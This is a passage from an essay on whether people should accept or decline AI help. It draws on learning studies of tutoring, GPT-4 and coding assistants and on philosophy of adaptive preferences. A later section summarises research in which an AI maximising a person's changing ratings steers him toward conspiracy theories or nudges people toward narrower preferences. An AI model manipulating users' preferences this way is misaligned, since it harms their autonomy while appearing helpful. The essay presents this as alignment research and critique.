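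Bostrom mentions only briefly the idea of zones where the AI doesn't help, but Alexander liked this idea best. A climber who fell there could die, which would restore the pressure that Ruth lost on her mountain walk. But if an injured climber shouted that she had changed her mind, someone would have to have decided in advance whether the AI should rescue her. That raises the separate question of whether people may give up their later options.

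Most climbers wouldn't need such a zone. They already use ropes, and in the Alps they climb within reach of rescue helicopters. Rescue makes a fall less serious, but it doesn't get anyone to the summit, and a climber who has to be rescued has still failed. A guaranteed rescue therefore leaves most of the difficulty in place and spoils the climb only for people who think danger is part of the point.

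### Games with an easier way

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known explanation of why people turn down easier methods. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there and drop it in, but she accepts a rule against that because the rule makes golf possible.

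On this account, the AI's offer doesn't threaten the climber. An obstacle is unnecessary only if it can be avoided, so every game has an easier method that its players refuse to use. The helicopter was already such a method, and the superintelligence is a more convenient one. Her refusal makes as much sense as the golfer's, and she can explain it the same way.

By Suits's definition, a game's obstacles are unnecessary, so nobody needs the player to overcome them. The researcher has no right to treat her work as a game while patients are still waiting for a cure, though she can once they have it. The novelist can set herself a rule against AI help, but it won't satisfy her if she wanted her book to be needed.

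Suits saw this difficulty himself. He imagined a utopia in which machines have done all the useful work and discovered everything there is to know. One inhabitant wants to build houses and another wants to make scientific discoveries, so they do these things as games. Later, Suits's Grasshopper has a vision of people who can't bear the idea that their lives are only games. They start to convince themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and that solved scientific problems need solving again.

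That is a danger for people who decline help. The climber knows that nobody needs her to reach the summit, so she has no reason to pretend otherwise. But the researcher might convince herself that the AI's cure can't be trusted, because then her own work would matter again. Her doubts could be correct, especially with today's systems, which make mistakes. But she would have a strong motive to doubt the cure, so she should let someone else check it.

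### Marathons and hand-knitted sweaters

A common reply is that people already do things the hard way when easier ways are available. They run marathons along roads that have buses, and they knit sweaters from wool that costs more than a finished sweater. Few people think buses make marathons meaningless. Runners also rarely have to justify not taking the bus, which suggests that the burden Velleman described can be very light when other people understand and respect the activity.

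The reply is good but limited. It disproves the claim that an easier method always makes the hard way pointless, and it applies to the climber, Ruth's letters and much of the novelist's work. It also suggests that people who decline AI help would benefit from shared rules and company. A runner has a recognized distance, a set of rules and thousands of other people running the same morning. The only person in her town who refuses AI help with something has to make up the rules herself and explain them to others.

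But marathons take up a small part of most runners' lives. On Monday the runner goes back to a job and a family that need her, and her running may be satisfying partly because the rest of her week is full of things she has to do. Nobody knows how it would feel if everything were optional, like the marathon. Retirement is the closest example we have, but retired people still look after grandchildren and sick friends, and many can look back on decades of work that somebody needed.

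The bus is also a poor substitute for running because it gets the runner to the finish without making her fit. Bostrom's robots would make her fit overnight, so people would no longer need to run for their health, and only those who like running for its own sake would still have a reason to do it. We can't tell from the crowd at a marathon today how many runners that would be.

A marathon runner who gets on a bus at kilometer 30 also knows immediately that she hasn't run a marathon. But when Ruth asks the AI for the finished translation, the exercise is done and the Spanish is correct, so she may not notice for months that she has stopped learning.

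## Do people choose the amount of help that serves them?

If Ruth can go months without noticing that she has stopped learning Spanish, she can also fail to notice that she is taking too much help. She could choose the wrong amount of help in three ways. She might believe that reading a finished translation teaches her as much as writing her own. She might know that it doesn't but ask for a translation anyway because she is tired. Or she might get stuck on the subjunctive and never ask for the explanation she needs.

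People who misjudge what help does, or who give in to the temptation to use it, usually take too much, while people who fail to ask for help get too little. A cap can only reduce the losses of people who take too much, so it matters whether taking too much or too little is more common. It also matters whether the person wanted the skill, as Ruth does and the tourist in Madrid doesn't.

### Students who never log on

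In spring 2021 Aspire Public Schools, a network of charter schools in California, gave 7,000 students aged roughly 11 to 18 free, unlimited chat with human tutors. Students had to log on and ask for help. Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2025) found in *The inequity of opt-in educational resources* that only 19% ever did so without encouragement.

The students who seemed to need tutoring most were the least likely to use it. In the supplement to *The inequity of opt-in educational resources*, 12% of students who had failed a course the previous autumn logged on at least once, compared with 23% of those who had passed everything. Students who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, a sign of low family income, used the service about as often as the others.

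Many of the students who didn't use the tutoring probably missed something useful. Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring*, written by two of the researchers, reports that students who used it became more likely to pass all their courses. Low use doesn't prove that students chose badly, though, since some may have had a parent or a friend to ask.

The researchers also ran a randomized trial with 4,763 of the students, in which they sent encouraging messages to students, their parents, both or neither. Messages to students alone had no effect. Messages to both raised use by 46%, and students who had failed a course became as likely to log on as their classmates. Even in that group, only about a quarter of students ever tried the service.

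Students were 7.8 percentage points more likely to log on when their parents also got messages than when only the students did, and 4.4 points more likely to pass all their courses. Tutoring alone could explain the higher pass rate only if it helped a remarkably large share of the extra users pass everything. The parents may also have helped in other ways, such as checking homework.

This was one school network during a pandemic, but other school systems have the same problem. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, has found that some report usage below 2%.

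### Too many hints and too few

Students also misjudge help when it is immediately available. Long before chatbots, schools used tutoring programs that let students click a button for a hint. A typical program offers several hints for each problem, and the last one gives the answer.

*Limitations of Student Control* (Aleven and Koedinger, 2000) examined whether students know when they need help, and found that they often made several errors in a row without asking for a hint. *Hints* (Razzaq and Heffernan) reports that a later study by Aleven and other colleagues classed 72% of student actions as unproductive help-seeking. That share depends heavily on what researchers count as productive.

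Some students ask for far too much help. LearnLab's *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren* describes a 2006 study in which 30% of students' actions were rapid requests for one hint after another. A student who does this reaches the answer without reading much of the hints that lead to it.

Razzaq and Heffernan found that weaker students asked for about twice as many hints as stronger ones (11 compared with 5.4). The opposite happened with the tutors in California. Perhaps struggling students will ask for help if it takes one click in the middle of a lesson, but not if they have to log on after school and explain their problem to a stranger. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the difference.

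### High-school students with GPT-4

An AI assistant makes the last hint available immediately, for any problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal PNAS in 2025, reports an experiment on how this affects students, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The students practiced mathematics in three groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. One group used GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

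An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

These percentages are relative to the control group. If a student without AI got 20 out of 50 in practice, a similar student with GPT Base would get about 30, and one with GPT Tutor about 45. If the student without AI also got 20 on the later test, the one who had practiced with GPT Base would get about 17. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the students without AI last.

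The researchers assigned the programs, so we don't know which one students would have picked. But students with GPT Base did choose how to use it. They could have asked it for hints, but many used it as a "crutch," as the researchers put it. They copied its answers even when these were wrong, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. They also overestimated how much they had learned, so they at least partly misjudged how the help was affecting them, though some may have known and copied anyway.

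The experiment covered much more than a single lesson, about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. But it doesn't show what happens to a student who uses AI for every subject for years, or who has had time to learn from a bad exam.

### Programmers learning a new tool

One might expect adults who need a skill for their work to choose better. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. One group had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

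InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people in that group spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. People who handed over all the coding were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. People who had the assistant write code and then asked it questions until they understood the code took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Those who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as people without AI.

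The roughly 26 AI users were divided among six patterns, so each of these averages comes from only a handful of people. Those who asked for explanations may also have been more curious to begin with. The researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which is a good reason to let the AI write the code. A programmer with a deadline on Friday may be right to accept a worse understanding of Trio. She makes a mistake only if she thinks she is learning it, or if she wanted to learn it more than she wanted to finish early.

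### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials, with 1,222 people in total. In the first experiment, adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. Those with the sidebar could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

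Liu and colleagues noticed a flaw in this experiment. They had excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but somebody who couldn't do fractions could pass that test with the AI's answers. Weak participants may therefore have stayed in the AI group but been excluded from the control group. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they based exclusions on an initial test taken without AI. The gap fell from 17 points to 6 (71% for the AI group and 77% for the control group), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse and gave up more often after AI help.

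In the second experiment the researchers asked people how they had mainly used the AI:

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved later without AI | Skipped later |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI offered | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers scored 12 points below the control group and people who asked for hints scored almost the same as it, but much of the gap between them could come from the kind of person who chose each type of help. People who had the AI and ignored it scored 12 points above the control group, although neither group had used AI. That difference probably comes from the kind of person who ignores an assistant, since the AI itself can hardly have caused it. All the groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but it consisted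 of three easy problems and may have missed real differences. The 6-point gap is safer evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups it compares.

Most people with the AI chose answers, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people choose badly when they set their own level of help. They were earning $3.40 for about 15 minutes' work, whether or not they got anything right. The researchers had told them they would have the AI for only some of the problems, but didn't warn them just before removing it. Someone who doesn't want to improve at fractions isn't making a mistake by typing "answer?" The trial shows that taking answers can weaken people's later performance within 15 minutes, but not how many of them would have regretted it.

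### When AI help does no harm

People can also learn from AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people in which ChatGPT wrote hints for mathematics problems in four subject areas. Learners who got these hints gained 17%, while those with no help gained 1.85%. Hints by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The learners got help written to teach them a particular problem and couldn't ask a chatbot for whatever they liked.

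People with a strong reason to perform without AI may also use it more carefully. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted practice tended to improve more slowly, but this wasn't true of users linked to the teams of two elite competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students and the ICPC for universities. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted further toward the AI-like pattern did better without AI.

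One explanation is that people who have to compete without AI learn to use it to practice rather than to replace practice. Another, which the researchers favor, is that the competitions select people who already use AI that way. The researchers inferred AI use from practice records and didn't assign anyone to use it, so other differences between users could also explain the pattern.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between short and long interventions, or between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. The model comparison makes it less likely that greater capability alone has solved the problem in the newer models on sale in late 2026, though the analysis didn't cover them.

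*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that AI often improves people's immediate work while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how the help works, but it doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. It notes that companies can easily see how much work people do with AI but have few ways to see what they can still do without it. Ruth has the same problem with her Spanish exercises.

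### Asking for help or having it arrive

Razzaq and Heffernan compared hints on request with automatic hints, which might help people who fail to ask. Of the 72 eighth-graders in the study, 61 completed both versions of the exercise. Scores rose by 13.7 points when students had to click for a hint and by only 4 points when a hint appeared after every error.

Students who asked for many hints accounted for most of the difference. For those who asked for few, the two versions worked about equally well, perhaps because some of them needed hints but wouldn't have asked. The students already knew the version with a button, and the experiment took one class period, so the automatic hints may have worked less well because they were unfamiliar. Still, the students in this class judged when they needed a hint more accurately than a simple rule predicted it.

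Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, let people set their own rule for when an AI would help them solve sliding-car puzzles. The 66 adults started each puzzle with $3 and lost a cent per second and five cents for every move the AI made. One group clicked a button for help. Another group set a waiting time before starting each puzzle, and the AI stepped in if they did nothing for that long. A third group had no AI.

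Button and timer users performed about equally well and used a similar number of AI moves, but timer users had a better opinion of the AI. They also spent longer without acting before help came, about 7 seconds compared with 5, though nobody tested whether they learned anything in that time. Timer users chose the waiting time in advance and couldn't change it during the puzzle, so it worked much like a personal setting.

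Unusually, people in this experiment also paid for help with their own money, because they kept their average remaining budget as a bonus. Both groups with AI made fewer wasted moves, but they got no further with the puzzles overall than people without it, and the timer group ended up with less money. The button group seemed to as well, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Some people apparently bought more help than it was worth to them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each group had only 22 people and the timer group's result only just reached significance.

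Help that arrives at the wrong moment drives people away. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) watched ten people with computer science degrees play a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. An AI helper commented every time they added a link to their solution, unless they turned this off. At least five minimized or abandoned the helper, and four complained about the interruptions. One said it gave him the answer before he had asked. Several of the same players liked its explanations when they sought them out.

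The players also wanted very different amounts of help. One wanted "the whole picture," while another disliked hints and would open a tool only after failing repeatedly. A third said he needed a full explanation when far from a solution and just a hint when close. A single setting for the whole game wouldn't suit him, even if he chose it himself. Ten players are too few to show how common these preferences are, but enough to show that the right level may change several times in an hour.

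Better timing might make unasked help welcome. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, note that in earlier research often fewer than 10% of survey respondents used optional clarifications. They built a system that used skin sensors and mouse movements to guess when a person was struggling with a factual question, and then offered an AI explanation. In a study of 32 people, well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%. People also accepted it more often than help that came at random or at deliberately wrong moments. But participants answered with the explanation in front of them, as the Turkish students did during practice, and nobody checked what they knew afterwards.

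### What information and better design can correct

Information should help most when people misjudge what AI does to their skills. Ruth could write a paragraph of Spanish without help once a month and compare it with the last one to find out quickly whether the finished translations were teaching her anything. Students in the Turkish experiment got this information only from a test after practice ended. It would be useful to know whether they would have used GPT Base differently the next time.

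Information does much less for people who don't ask for help. The California students who received mail and emails about free tutoring used it no more than students who heard nothing extra. Carly Robinson, who led the study, told The Hechinger Report that just telling students about a service isn't enough. Students used the tutoring more when their parents also got messages. A reminder from someone at home may have worked because students hadn't read the emails or had put off logging on. A hint button inside the exercise removes some of the effort of getting help.

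Researchers have also tried to teach students to ask for help at the right time. *Help Helps, but only so Much* (Aleven, Roll and colleagues) describes the Help Tutor, a program that commented on students' use of hints while they worked. Students began to use help more deliberately. But according to *When Students Should Seek Help*, efforts of this kind hadn't improved how well students learned the subject itself, possibly because researchers hadn't worked out when students need help. Students do choose badly, but these results should worry anyone who wants to overrule people's choices for their own good.

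Someone who takes the finished translation because it's late, knowing it will teach her nothing, doesn't need more information. A design that makes the answer harder to get can help her. GPT Tutor gave hints and held back answers, which prevented most of the loss. But it placed the same limit on the whole class, so its success doesn't show that students would do as well if each of them could switch between GPT Tutor and GPT Base. Users of ChatGPT's study mode can leave it by pressing one key. Whether Ruth should be able to lock herself in is a question about self-control that these experiments didn't test.

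A superintelligence could solve some of these problems. It might identify exactly when she needed a hint, which no tutoring program does, and it could tell her truthfully how much Spanish she had missed learning by taking each finished translation. But if she was tired one evening and gave in, it could still stop her only by refusing something she had asked for.

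## Can a preference be trusted if living with help, or without it, has shaped it?

The experiments on hints and tutoring compared people's choices with something they already wanted, such as passing a course. But if Ruth took finished translations for ten years, she might stop wanting to learn Spanish. She would then be getting the help she wanted, so no quiz could show that she had chosen badly.

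Two invented people, Martin and Irene, have more extreme histories. Martin has let an AI choose his meals, jobs and holidays for fifteen years. He is content and says he doesn't want to decide anything. Irene has always lived where nobody could get AI help. She despises it and says that people who use it must have nothing of their own to say. Nobody has Martin's history yet, because today's assistants are too new and too limited, but a superintelligence could run someone's life for that long. A milder version of Irene could exist today.

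### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox sees some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they are too sour. *Sour grapes*, an essay by the social theorist Jon Elster that shares its title with his 1983 book, uses the fox to raise a problem with judging a society by how well it gives people what they want. If a farmer fenced off the vine, the fox would say he had lost nothing. But he stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor argument for the fence.

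The fox has an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms by adjusting, usually without realizing it, to the options they have. Wanting things you can't get is painful, and Elster thinks the mind unconsciously relieves that pain. He contrasts this with deliberately training your character, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Someone who does that notices her frustration, understands its cause and sets out to want something else.

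The results can differ too. People who adapt without realizing it tend to disparage what they can't have, and to go too far, while people who train themselves try to appreciate what they do have. In Elster's example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Irene's contempt sounds like the first response. If she had decided to enjoy doing her own accounts because nobody else was going to do them, Elster would not object.

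Elster also separates adapting from learning. A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he now knows what both places are like, or because he has got used to the city. If he went back to the farm, what he had learned would normally stay with him, whereas a preference that came from habit would fade. Elster admits that this sign isn't perfect, since some addictions don't fade either.

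Elster couldn't define an autonomous preference, but he suggested some ways to rule out sour grapes. One is to ask whether the person could do otherwise and knows it. If Irene knew she could get AI help tomorrow and still wanted to do without it, necessity wouldn't be the cause of her preference. At the moment she can't get it, so her contempt might be sour grapes. Her other wants may provide weaker evidence. If she openly longs for a car and a nearby doctor, which she also can't have, she evidently doesn't sour on everything out of reach.

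Martin does much better on this test. He could have chosen his own dinner on any night in fifteen years, so a lack of choice isn't why he gave up deciding. But the test rules out only sour grapes, and Elster says that other disreputable mechanisms may still be at work. Martin may also have lost the ability to decide. If he would now choose badly and panic, a life of competent decisions is as far out of his reach as the grapes were for the fox, and Elster would expect him to have no interest in it.

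Elster's other test is whether a preference has reversed. If the fox used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, giving up on grapes is no reason for him to start preferring strawberries. Elster also describes a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than anything else, including a free man. At 25, Martin would rather have picked his own job than had the AI pick it, and at 40 he prefers the opposite. That reversal is suspicious, but it could also have happened if he had simply learned that the AI picked better jobs.

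Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that unconsciously adapting one's preferences is bad for autonomy but thinks Elster failed to explain why. The lack of awareness can't be the whole problem, because we don't consciously form most of our preferences, including the wish to eat when we are hungry. Colburn argues that the explanation for an adaptive preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, people may come out wanting some. They can't sincerely give the frames as their reason, and once they know about them, they must either find another reason or disown the desire. Likewise, the fox in the fable can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realizes that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

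This suggests an easy test: tell people the likely explanation for their preference and see whether they keep it. Martin might cheerfully agree that he is out of practice and finds decisions stressful, and still not want to make any. His preference would then pass. If the true explanation were that the company behind his AI makes more money when he doesn't decide, he would find that much harder to give as his reason, and his preference would fail. Irene can't comfortably say that she despises AI help because she couldn't have it, but she may have other reasons that she can give.

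### Judging a preference by the life it leads to

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about adaptation for a more practical reason. People in terrible circumstances sometimes report being satisfied, so a government that relied on such reports could conclude that they needed nothing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as well-being higher than a person's objective circumstances warrant. Sen and Nussbaum therefore also look at what people can do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in public life.

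Nussbaum's list of essential capabilities includes practical reason, the ability to form your own idea of a good life and plan for it. She cares about whether you have the ability, not whether you use it. Someone who is fasting, for example, still has the ability to eat, which a starving person lacks. On this view, Martin's preference is acceptable if he could take over his own life next week, but alarming if he couldn't. Irene's contempt is harmless while she is healthy and has friends and enough money. If it led her to refuse an AI's warning about a treatable cancer, it would be a bad preference however she had acquired it.

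The philosopher Serene Khader also judges preferences by the lives they lead to. According to a review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she thinks the trouble with oppressed people's preferences is that they fail to lead to flourishing lives, rather than a lack of autonomy. She treats oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices among poor options. Irene's contempt may have been a sensible way to live without something she couldn't get. It would become a problem only if it now kept her from living well.

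Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further and argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes good ones from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. This is attractive because nearly everyone adjusts to limits, and few people would be better off at 50 still longing to be a professional footballer. If Martin and Irene each stand by their preferences after thinking about them, Bruckner's approach gives us no reason to object to either.

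But the appraisal may have adapted too. Colburn discusses a wife who has learned to value obedience so much that she disapproves of her own wish not to wash the dishes. Her considered judgment is the part of her we have most reason to distrust. Martin has an additional problem, because he might ask the AI whether he ought to mind.

So Elster's freedom test counts more against Irene's preference, since only she lacked the other option, while Nussbaum and Khader have more reason to worry about Martin's, since Irene may be living perfectly well. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, finds little agreement among philosophers about what makes adaptive preferences a problem, and replies to Dale Dorsey, who thinks adaptation is irrelevant and that something else must be wrong with the bad cases. Dorsey may be right that a preference isn't defective just because it adapted,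 but its origin still affects how much we can learn from it. We usually trust people's preferences partly because they have compared the options, and Irene hasn't.

Martin's contentment doesn't settle the question either. Elster imagines that industrialization gave people more than before but made them want more still, so they were less happy than their grandparents but would have hated to go back. He thinks the change could still have been for the better, because a large gain in autonomy can be worth some loss of satisfaction. If he is right, Martin might be better off making his own decisions again, even if he enjoyed his life a little less.

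### You can't know what the other life is like

Irene may not be able to compare the options by imagining a life with AI help. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) argues that this method can't work for some choices. Suppose Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You can learn everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what being one is like. You also can't rely on friends who have accepted, because they now judge as vampires do.

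The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that change both what people know and who they are, such as falling in love. Trying an unfamiliar fruit teaches you what it tastes like but leaves you the same person, whereas becoming a parent can change what you care about most. Such experiences undermine the usual way of making a decision, which is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be for you and pick the best. You can't imagine the outcome well enough beforehand, and your standards may have changed by the time you live with it.

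An afternoon with a tutoring program is more like trying the fruit, while fifteen years of Martin's life are more like having a child, although he never faced a single large decision. He let the AI choose dinner, then a holiday, then a job. Carel and Kidd's *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences arise gradually and cumulatively. Gradual change makes the problem harder to notice, because Martin never knew he was choosing what sort of person to become.

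Martin and Irene could therefore both be right about themselves, because each life may suit the person it has shaped. But Ruth can't tell from this which life to choose, because a life can be good for someone after it has changed them and still have been a bad choice for the person they were before.

### AI that changes what people want

The fox's preferences changed because of where the grapes were, but an AI can change people's preferences while trying to satisfy them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues pointed out that the usual methods of training AI to do what people want treat those wants as fixed. In the paper's mathematical model, each action the AI takes can alter both the world and the standards by which the person judges the next step.

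In the simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the theories, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. After three theories, the AI's total is +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they come, and plans at least three steps ahead, will always convert him.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simplified world in which a person has one of two sets of preferences and can't return from the new set to the old. If the new preferences can be satisfied better on average, by any fixed margin, then an AI will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and scores each moment by the preferences the person holds at the time. Suppose Martin rates his days at 7 while he still wants to make decisions and at 9 once he has stopped wanting to.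 If persuading him to stop annoys him enough to lose 100 points, the higher ratings make up the loss in 50 days. Over a year, the total is 630 points higher than if he hadn't changed. The AI doesn't need to dislike human independence to do this, because Martin is easier to please when he has no wishes of his own about things like dinner.

The obvious solution is to change whose judgment the AI serves. The paper compares eight possibilities, and each has a flaw:

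| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The AI gains by making him easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | His earlier objections don't count at all, so the AI has even more freedom to change him |
| Bob's at the start | The AI holds him to old views, or gives him what he asked for and leaves him miserable |
| What Bob's would have been without the AI | The AI gives up on helping him improve his views, and may still influence him badly |
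| Bob's at each moment, if the AI leaves his views to develop as they would have without it | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Bob's right now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and may still feed him clickbait |
| One chosen version of Bob's, such as his extrapolated volition | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it may still change him |
| That of every Bob who could exist, all of whom must like the result at least as much as inaction | They disagree so often that the AI may have to do nothing |

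The third rule can fail, although it looks safest. It is roughly what Ruth would get if her assistant treated her first setting as permanent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he finds that he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, because the original Derek wanted to be a poet.

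These results come from models and don't show how often assistants actually change people this way. Carroll and colleagues did argue that standard training methods resembled some of the flawed rules. Chatbot training, for example, often asked people to compare answers after reading them, which resembles judging by Bob's view at the end and can reward flattery. A ban on all influence would go too far, since language teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. In the model, good and bad influence can have exactly the same mathematical structure. Whether converting Bob is acceptable depends on what he is being converted to and how, which the model's numbers don't include.

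*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* is more pessimistic. It claims that AI systems more intelligent than people would gradually remove people's control over their lives, even if the systems understood human values perfectly and sought no power for themselves. It argues that most plans for safe AI treat a person's intentions as coming from outside the system, when every suggestion can slightly change what the person will want next.

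In a simulation that accompanies the argument, artificial people choose repeatedly among four actions that give equal reward in the long run. The values of the actions drift at random, and an AI identifies the best one and nudges its value up. In one version, the nudge is only 1/200 as strong as the random drift. After 10,000 steps, the people almost always choose the same action, and they collect more reward than they would have without the AI. Fixing the AI's estimate of what people want at the start makes little difference.

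Small nudges have this effect because random changes push in every direction and largely cancel out, while the AI tends to push toward the action that is already ahead. But the simulated people never get bored or try something new out of curiosity, and the AI has no reason to keep their options open. The simulation therefore shows that a helpful AI could narrow what people want, but not that it is guaranteed to.

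One reader objected that people like having several good options, so an AI that had learned human values would preserve those options. But Martin used to want options, and an AI that studied him today would learn that he no longer does, so it might not preserve them. The proposed remedy is for AI systems to protect people's ability to choose as a separate goal and rely much less on what people say they want at the time. That might keep Martin's options open, but the AI would also have to ignore him when he asked it to decide.

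### Trying both lives

Elster suggested that people could try new ways of living without committing themselves, and that the preferences of someone who had experienced both ways should count for more. Suppose Martin spent a year with AI help and a year without it, and someone asked him at the end of each year which he preferred. If he gave the same answer both times, we could reasonably trust his preference more, though a lasting preference for help could still be an addiction. If he preferred whichever year he had just had, his circumstances would be shaping his preferences, and we would learn little from either answer. He might also prefer whichever he didn't have, like Elster's Parisian who would rather live in London until he moves there.

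The length of the trial matters a great deal. In his first month without AI, Martin would make bad decisions slowly and hate it, just as people who haven't exercised for fifteen years hate their first run. Irene might dislike her first month of help because she didn't know what to ask for. A longer trial would be fairer, but it might also change them, and then the person judging would no longer be the one who had asked the question. Elster also noticed that people who lived in the country every second year would choose "with more information, but also with less character." Someone who had never stayed with anything long enough to become good at it might know both lives well without being much attached to either.

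Ruth could instead ask people who have lived both ways. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, the psychologist M. J. Crockett points out that other parents can't tell you how parenthood will feel to you. But they can tell you how much they slept. People who had given up AI help could tell Ruth how long it took them to write a decent letter again and whether their friends had noticed a difference, but not whether she would be glad to have given it up.

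People who switch and don't switch back are also an unusual group. Those who return to doing things themselves were probably already unhappy with AI help. A survey would have to sample people who switched for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as moving somewhere with no internet connection. For now, almost every adult remembers life without AI assistants, but that share will shrink as more people grow up with assistants and form their preferences while living with them.

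### Nesov's hypothetical lives

Vladimir Nesov proposes a test that wouldn't require anyone to live twice. His essay *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* starts from the fact that people are highly path dependent, meaning that different events would turn the same person into someone very different. Martin would have become another man if his connection had failed in the first year. But the collection of all the life stories he could have had, under every possible influence, depends only on what he was like at the start, even though each story depends on the events in it.

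Some of those stories don't count, such as ones in which something rewrites Martin's brain, because the decisions that follow are no longer his. Nesov would keep stories without superintelligences or very skilled swindlers, and stories in which Martin's thinking improves mildly and without interference. Together, Martin's decisions in these stories would show what he really wants. A superintelligence could imagine the stories, but making his decisions for him would spoil the result. Extrapolated volition is a related idea, but Nesov puts more weight on decisions that people work out for themselves.

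For Martin, this would be much better than a single interview. If he gave up deciding in nearly all of his possible lives, including those where he loved deciding at first, his preference would seem to be his own. If he gave it up only in lives where an AI had chosen his dinner since he was 25, his preference would seem to come from that AI.

Choosing which lives to keep is difficult. A life with no superintelligence is like Irene's, so a collection of mostly such lives would contain very few people like Martin who knew what they were turning down. Adding lives with a great deal of AI help would bring back the influence the test is meant to exclude. Nesov wants the people in the stories to settle most of this themselves, so that what counts as a legitimate life depends on what they decide in legitimate lives. That may have more than one consistent answer, and one might favor Martin while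 another favors Irene.

A commenter on the essay thought it missed the main danger, that people would defer to the AI and never develop skills such as controlling their urges. Nesov replied that he was only showing that human decisions would still make sense, and still be needed, in a world with a superintelligence. The commenter's worry remains, since imaginary Martins who decide well would not make the real Martin any better at deciding. Nobody can compute these imaginary lives today, so Ruth can only do a rough version herself, by asking whether she would still want her setting if she had come to it from the opposite direction.

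### Is it paternalism to doubt what people want?

Anyone who dislikes what Martin says can claim that his past made him say it, and he can't prove otherwise. Philosophers have had a similar argument about women who seem to accept abuse. *Adaptive Preferences*, a study of what the public thinks about such a case, describes theories on which these women are irrational or lack autonomy, and others on which accepting abuse can be a sound response to their alternatives. Khader, who holds the second kind of view, objects to Western feminists who portray women in other countries as mere victims of backward cultures.

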